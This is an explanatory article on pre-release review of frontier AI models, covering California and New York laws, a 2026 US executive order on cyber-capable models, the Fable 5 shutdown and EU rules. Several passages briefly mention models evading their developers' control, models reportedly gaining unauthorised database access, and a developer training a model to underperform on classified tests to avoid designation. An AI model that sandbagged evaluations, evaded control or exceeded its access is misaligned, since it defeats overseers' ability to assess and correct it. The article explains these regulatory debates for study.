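# Pre-release review of frontier AI models: staged approval, qualified reviewers and appeals

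## What is pre-release review of a frontier AI model?

In a pre-release review of a frontier AI model, people who did not build the model examine it before its developer makes it available outside the company. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and the usual examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The reviewers may work for a government, an independent organisation or a separate department of the developer. Some can only report what they find, while others can hold the model back until the developer has dealt with the problems they found.

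The harms at issue are large. California's law on frontier models, reproduced in full as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's law has the same definition. Both states require developers to publish reports about these risks, but neither requires them to get permission before releasing a model.

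### The life of a model, and where a gate could stand

Development starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) until the network predicts a very large body of text, code and images well. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers then make the model usable by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a high score on a task.

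The company's own staff then usually start using the model, for instance to write software. This internal deployment can begin well before the public hears of the model. The company often then makes a limited release to outside testers or selected customers. General release follows, either through an app and a paid connection to the company's servers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Later updates may involve further training, new tools or looser restrictions.

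A gate is a point in this sequence that the developer may pass only with a named party's approval. The recorded approval is called a sign-off. A gate could come before any step, but what the reviewer can examine depends on the step. Before pretraining there is no model to test, so the reviewer can examine only the plans and the security arrangements. The reviewer has the most evidence just before general release, but by then the weights have been exposed to theft for months, and the staff may already depend on the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the gate at release is also the last useful one, because nobody can recall the copies.

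The definitions in the state laws identify several of these points, but the laws create no gates. California's law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore give a model to outside testers without deploying it. Large developers must describe how they review risks before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A substantially modified version of an existing model requires a new report, though the developer explains in its own published rules how it decides which changes are substantial.

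A gate for updates would have the same weakness. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, their summary of a 2023 white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager write that researchers have regularly found new capabilities in existing models through fine-tuning, tool use and prompting. An update that looks minor to the company may therefore change what the model can do, and the product in use in June may be rather different from the one approved in March.

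### Testing, auditing, approving and licensing

Four activities often go under the name of "review" or "oversight". They have different objects, and a bad result leads to different things.

| Activity | Object | Who acts | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What one model can do and how it behaves | The developer's staff or a third-party evaluator (an organisation independent of the developer) | The tester reports it, and the developer decides what to do |
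| Auditing a company | Whether the company keeps to the law and its own rules | An independent auditor | The company corrects its practice or faces a penalty; its models may stay on the market |
| Approving a release | Whether the evidence on one model meets a standard | A regulator or another body with the power to refuse | The model stays unreleased until the developer has fixed the problem |
| Licensing a developer | Whether the company is fit to build or release such models at all | A licensing authority | The authority refuses, suspends or withdraws the licence, which affects every model the licence covers |

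Testing produces evidence about a model but does not decide whether the developer can release it. If a third-party evaluator finds that a model gives alarming help with a pathogen, the developer can still release it unless a rule or promise prevents that. A compliance audit can miss the same danger. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that adds independent compliance audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A company with lax safety rules could pass such an audit by following them and still release a dangerous model.

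Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has approved it based on tests, as with new medicines. A power only to block releases is weaker, because a release goes ahead if the regulator does nothing, whereas approval regulation would hold it back. That difference could decide most cases at an agency short of staff. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

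From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. This resembles a licence, but it is only registration, because nobody assesses whether the company is competent or its models are safe. The specific penalty for not having a current statement on file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

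### The compute threshold

Proposals for pre-release review cover only some AI models, so a law needs a rule for selecting them. The common choice is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, as does the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

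Training a standard language model takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Each token requires about two operations per weight to process and about four more to calculate corrections to the weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP. Training one with one trillion weights on the same data takes about 10^26 FLOP.

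This measure is attractive because a developer can work it out before training starts. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year, and the factors it must weigh include whether they can be applied early, are simple and can be verified by outsiders. A count of operations is simpler than any judgement of how dangerous a model is, and it can be made earlier because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

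A compute threshold measures how much computation went into training a model. More computation tends to give a more capable model, and a more capable model is more likely to have dangerous capabilities, but neither is always true. Better algorithms let later developers reach the same ability with less computation. So does distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended law dropped them. Giving a finished model new tools can also make it more capable without adding to the training total. And many models above the threshold may turn out to be harmless.

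California's legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The threshold is best understood as a screen for choosing which models to examine. The examination itself has to establish the risk.

Both states count the computing used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run, so, as Cooley notes, a model that starts below the threshold can cross it afterwards. Both also impose the heavier duties only on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue together with their affiliates. A small company with a very powerful model would have to provide a basic report and notice of serious incidents, but would not have to publish a safety framework or summarize its risk assessments.

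### Why outsiders, and why not

The argument for outside reviewers is that a developer knows far more about its model than anyone else and earns money by releasing it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the final report of an expert group that advised California on frontier AI: "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare."

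The case for pre-release review holds even if developers act in good faith. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed without intensive testing, so an honest developer in a hurry may miss them. They expect external scrutiny to make the assessment more rigorous as well as more accountable. Their white paper had co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and they told readers that it was healthy to suspect industry bias.

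Outside review is desirable because outsiders know less about a model than the company that built it, but this also makes them less able to judge it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as one answer. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies then check their claims. The paper also notes that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave the public exposed. The risk of entrenching bad policy favours gathering evidence first, but it is a weaker reason for waiting once incidents have begun, and the paper reports that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

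The most common objection to pre-release review is delay. While reviewers work, customers go without a useful product and competitors catch up. The cost of this delay is hard to estimate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a few weeks of review for a handful of models.

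Leaks are a more practical worry. A serious reviewer needs access to the unreleased model, details of its safeguards and perhaps test results on weapons, and every additional person or computer with access is another way for these to get out. The state laws address a milder version of this problem by letting developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They also exempt the summaries of internal-use risks that developers send to the state from public-records requests. These measures don't help much when the reviewer has to handle the model itself.

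Pre-release review also creates a risk of political control. An official who can refuse a release on safety grounds can also refuse it to punish a company or favour its rival, or can make approval depend on what the model tells people about politics. Anderljung and colleagues worry that companies could capture the regulator, and suggest cooling-off periods for staff who move between the two. A reviewing body would need protection from both political and company influence, and protection from political influence is harder to arrange when the government is a large customer for the models.

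### From permission to disclosure

The comparison with medicines predates current AI models. In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. He was writing about algorithms in general.

The idea reached Congress in May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Altman suggested an agency that would license work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide deployment, similar to the FDA's. Much of the later discussion did not distinguish Altman's proposal to license developers from Marcus's proposal to approve releases.

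*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, followed within months. Its abstract sets out three building blocks: processes for setting standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and mechanisms for compliance, with licensing as one option. The summary explicitly leaves open whether a licensing regime was warranted or feasible at the time.

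State legislators mostly took up the second block. California's first attempt, SB 1047 of 2024, would have gone further by requiring safety protocols before training began and safeguards subject to third-party audit before release, and by prohibiting the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 as a disclosure statute. Before passing it, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure, according to the Assembly analysis.

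New York similarly weakened its law after the governor had signed it. Under the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a large developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it needed an independent audit every year. In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act, which she signed on March 27, 2026, contains neither the prohibition nor the audit. Even the original prohibition fell short of approval regulation, because the developer would have judged its own model before release and the state could have disagreed only afterwards.

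The final text does not prohibit unsafe releases, and no official decides whether a model may be released. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. If a large developer fails to comply with its own published framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York can therefore enforce a company's written commitment not to release a model above some level of danger. But the company may rewrite the framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

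The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. By November 2026, the state had opened its registration portal and the attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems and help the state's regulator review the frameworks that companies submit, The Paypers reports. By then, federal reviews of the models themselves before release had begun under a 2026 executive order.

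## What happened when the US government began reviewing models before release?

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining powerful AI models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate and compulsory power, against two models that Anthropic was already offering. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Officials finished the voluntary scheme around the start of August, and the White House kept it secret.

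### Testing by agreement

The government was already testing models when Trump signed the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It had announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the new administration's priorities.

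The agreements let government staff test a model before its public release and keep studying it afterwards. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so testers who get only refusals learn little about what it could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Staff from other agencies may join the testing, which can take place in classified settings.

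By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many took place before a release or whether any led a developer to change or hold back a model, so the figure is evidence that CAISI had access to models but not that its testing had an effect.

CAISI could not block a release, and it had little money and unsteady leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

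### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order dealt with hacking. In April, Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic says the model has found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The same skill can help defenders patch flaws and criminals exploit them, so it matters who gets the model first.

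Trump had planned to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders reportedly changed his mind (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, says the original draft gave the government access up to 90 days before release, compared with 30 in the signed order. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. If that was the 90-day draft, the shorter window was the main change made during the delay.

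Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up the scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers.

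Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company could use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own systems before attackers had the same tool.

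| Point | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a threshold of cyber capability | The threshold and the tests, which are classified |
| Who decides | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | How much evidence the director needs |
| How long | Access for up to 30 days | When the period starts and whether officials can extend it |
| What follows | Release to trusted partners | What the government can ask for if it finds a danger |
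| Who gets early access | Partners chosen jointly by developer and government | Who is eligible |

The 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, although accounts of the order often describe them as a period before public release, which may come much later. The order sets no minimum period of access, so a developer that gave the government a week would still be within its terms.

The scheme also covers fewer dangers than the California and New York laws, which extend to biological weapons and loss of control. A model that was dangerously good at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the federal order. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements, but the order gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role in the new scheme.

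A capability threshold measures something closer to the danger than a compute threshold does. But a developer cannot tell before training whether its model will cross a capability threshold, and if the test is classified, the developer still has to ask the government after training.

The section on frontier models ends with a provision that it cannot be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can set up under that section, but a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control.

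### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. In it, the department told the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

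CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. An online service that does not know its users' nationality cannot block only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says developers should consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality, and calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

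The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a bypass method, presumably for the models' safeguards. That would be a serious reason to act, but outsiders could not check the claim.

They also had reason to suspect retaliation. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had fallen out with the government earlier in the year after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The letter gave no specific reasons, so nobody outside the government could rule out that the Commerce Department was retaliating, though the quarrel does not prove that it was.

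In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) writes that the shutdown lasted nineteen days, which would put the return of access at about July 1. De Mooy stresses that universities, health systems and banks that build on frontier models found that a government decision could cut off access to a critical supplier without warning, and that there was no published procedure for restoring it.

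### The limited start of GPT-5.6

That summer, the government intervened more mildly in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company opened to users in stages over two weeks. De Mooy describes this as part of an informal review process with no published criteria, no defined timelines, and no legal basis that she could identify beyond government pressure. The framework did not exist yet, so neither the developer nor the public could tell when the review had started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when the period expired.

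The process also produced a list of organisations approved for early access, which had about 100 members by early August. The government had not published the criteria for joining. De Mooy calls the list potentially the most consequential part of the process and describes it as industrial policy without accountability. This seems right, at least for cybersecurity companies, because a firm with early access can find and fix flaws for its clients while its competitors wait for the model.

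### The secret framework

The government was publishing less about its testing even before the framework was ready. In June it told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Associated Press confirmed in November that the office had stopped publishing, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. It is therefore well established that the reports stopped, but the evidence that the administration ordered this is weaker.

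On August 3 an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The White House also withheld the measures the testers would use, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

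Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). This goes further than the order, which provides for 30 days' access only to covered models. A practical reason for wanting broader access is that the NSA's director has to decide which models are covered, which is hard to do without testing some that turn out not to be.

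The White House had previewed the framework in August with a selected group of technology companies. Semafor, a news site, reported that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out. In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the document (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

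Because the framework's text is secret, much of what circulates about it comes from anonymous sources. One such claim is that it exempts open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. The order contains no such exemption. The exclusion of open-source companies from the preview isn't evidence of one either, because it concerns who saw the framework, not which models it covers. If the exemption exists, it is a large gap, because release is the last point at which such models can usefully be controlled.

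### Was it voluntary?

Participation was legally voluntary. The executive order sets no penalty for staying out, and De Mooy notes that such an order cannot impose new duties on companies unless an existing statute supports it. She says the president might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel them. Otherwise, she expects softer inducements, such as letting a company announce that its model had completed the government's security review.

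After the Fable 5 shutdown, a company deciding in July whether to show the NSA its next model knew that the Commerce Department could bar all foreign users with one letter, and that complying with such a ban might mean taking the product down everywhere. De Mooy thinks the developers probably concluded that resisting would be worse for them than going along. This is an inference about their motives, but it is reasonable, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill for access to foreign customers is not in a strong position to refuse its requests.

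The stronger claim, that officials used the shutdown to push companies into the scheme, has less support. The directive came seven weeks before the framework was finished, and Anthropic was already cooperating with federal testers under an agreement with CAISI dating from 2024. Its experience suggests that cooperation gave no protection against an export-control order, which, if anything, weakens the incentive to cooperate.

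Outsiders cannot check the order's promise that participation is voluntary, because the government has named neither the participants nor the covered models. They therefore could not recognise the obvious test case, a developer that declined a review, released a powerful model anyway and suffered no consequences.

### The argument over secrecy

Supporters see the scheme as a way to get early warning without a licensing requirement. Officials learn about a new hacking capability before criminals have it, and hospitals and banks get time to patch their systems. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, acknowledges that some will disagree with the 30-day window but calls a voluntary framework "a workable starting point". Whether 30 days is enough to find the dangers depends on what the testers have to look for.

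There is also a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid designation. A foreign intelligence service could use them to learn which attacks the NSA worries about and which it has overlooked.

De Mooy accepts that pre-release security review is reasonable in principle and that some technical details should stay classified, but she objects to keeping the rules secret. Export controls on encryption and computer hardware have for decades used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. An exporter could tell whether the rules applied without knowing how the government would examine the product. She proposes a similar public threshold for AI, based on computation or capability, while the tests would stay classified.

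The comparison is imperfect because anyone can read a key's length off a specification, whereas hacking ability has to be tested, and describing a capability precisely may give away part of the test. Still, the government could say that a model is covered if it can break into well-defended systems without human help, which would tell developers a good deal while revealing little to an adversary. Secrecy about the timing rules is even harder to justify, because knowing that a review ends after 30 days doesn't help anyone cheat on a hacking test.

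De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its grounds. Every review would end in one of a few defined results, such as release, release with conditions or a limited delay, with written reasons. The government would also publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. None of these measures would reveal the test questions. It is also unclear how a developer could challenge a decision it thought wrong, since the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

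The coalition's complaint is about competition. The companies that saw the framework in August could plan their releases around it, while others had to guess. This probably matters little to most small developers, because they are nowhere near building a model that the NSA would designate. It matters more to a smaller company close to the frontier, particularly one that publishes its weights.

Other critics worry about how much depends on the president and the people who can reach him. Pompilio points readers to Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein's analysis of the order, "AI Governance by Phone Call", on the legal site Lawfare. The title fits the calls that reportedly delayed the order in May. De Mooy fears that a process built on White House discretion will become the permanent way of governing frontier AI, without developers, researchers or the public having had a say.

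Opponents of any form of prior approval have had considerable influence on the policy. The order opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, argued in September that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, enforced by the Justice Department and other agencies, could already deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. These laws work tolerably well when a product injures identifiable customers and its maker can pay. They work much less well against a foreign hacker who uses a model to disable a hospital, because the court case comes after the damage and the hacker never appears in it.

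### October to December 2026

On September 29 the White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord on the companies' own controls and audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as an apparent shift since June, away from government scrutiny and towards what Trump called "self-policing". But the order remained in place alongside the accord.

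Trump announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, after deciding that the government should call AI "super intelligence". Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its main task is to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, examine existing laws and recommend what the government should do.

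At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models and accountability for them, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). This list is wider than the June order's and includes dangers that the NSA's cyber tests would not be designed to find. The Force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

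Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. He compared his approach to the early days of aviation, when the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The comparison is odd for an administration that has ruled out licensing, because American aviation safety depends on a regulator certifying an aircraft design before airlines can fly it.

Meanwhile, CAISI, the office with the most experience of testing models, may have lost some of its independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November, on condition of anonymity, that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and still had no permanent head. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that are awkward for the industry.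 Others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and perhaps more money, which it needs.

On December 3, members of the Force met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for independent board committees to review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates apply to the companies' own checks, not to the government's testing. The Force's recommendations on the federal role are due in February 2027.

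## What must a developer do before release in Europe and China?

The European Union and China place binding duties on developers before release, unlike the federal scheme in the United States. In the EU, a developer must assess whether its model could cause severe harm and report its reasoning to the European Commission, but it decides for itself whether to release the model. In China, a company must pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the public, and the review is mostly about what the chatbot says.

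### The EU's rules and the code behind them

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, but the Act gives little detail on how to do this.

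The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was then doing.

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed none of it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that doesn't sign must show its compliance another way. Under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

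### From notification to release

A developer's first duty in Europe is to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. This duty can therefore arise before the model exists. The developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the developer hasn't submitted a notification.

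The developer then needs a safety framework, a document describing how it will assess and control risks. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

Before release, the developer carries out a full risk assessment. The code requires every assessment to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The developer must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. For each risk, the developer describes how the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

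The developer judges the results against limits it has set itself. For each of the four named risks, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. For example, a model might reach one tier if it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The developer explains which tiers it considers acceptable and with what safeguards, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests underestimated what the model can do or someone bypasses the safeguards.

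The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This commits the developer not to release a dangerous model, but the developer also decides whether the risks are acceptable.

In a model report for the AI Office, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain who made the decision and how. The developer must also include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

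The report is not due until the day of release. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer sends an interim version with the main justification without delay. Suppose a company learns on March 1 that its model will cross the threshold and plans to release it on June 1. It must notify the Commission by March 15 and finalise its framework by April 12. With that extension, the full report could arrive around June 22, after the public has been using the model for three weeks.

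The rules for updates are stricter than those in the American state laws. If a deliberate change to a model, such as giving it new tools, undermines the case for its safety, the developer must finish a new assessment and an updated report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report every six months, with a few exceptions.

### External evaluation and its two exceptions

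Independent outsiders must normally evaluate the model as well. The code defines them as people or organisations with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and sets some requirements for their expertise. They should get deep access, including to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

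One of the two exceptions lets a developer skip external evaluation if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. The developer must justify this in the model report. Few organisations can do the work, so developers may often be unable to find an evaluator.

The other exception is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create any materially different way for the harm to occur. The developer may also disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. The exception makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined. But a model that has passed the developer's full assessment can become the reference for the next one. On one reading, a company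 that improved its models in small steps could therefore release several without an outside evaluation, although a model that was clearly the most capable yet would not qualify.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described external testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The legal text is less strict, because the Act requires evaluation but its recitals allow for internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. A company that has not signed the code therefore has more room to argue that its own tests are enough.

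### What the Commission can do

In this sequence, the Commission learns early that a model is coming, but the developer does not have to wait for its answer or get any official's approval before release.

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models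 start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

These powers are stronger than anything in the June 2026 American order, but they work best after release, when even a recall cannot retrieve published weights. A fine may also come years later. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft procedural rules from October 2026 would let several kinds of investigative step restart the five-year limit on fines, up to ten years in total.

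The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a company discuss the company's practices. It also has few people for anything more demanding. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported, before the new powers took effect, that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself.

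### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but this must be wrong, because Borak (2026) had reported the requests three days earlier in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The office sent the requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions covered safety, external evaluation, monitoring after release, copyright and training data.

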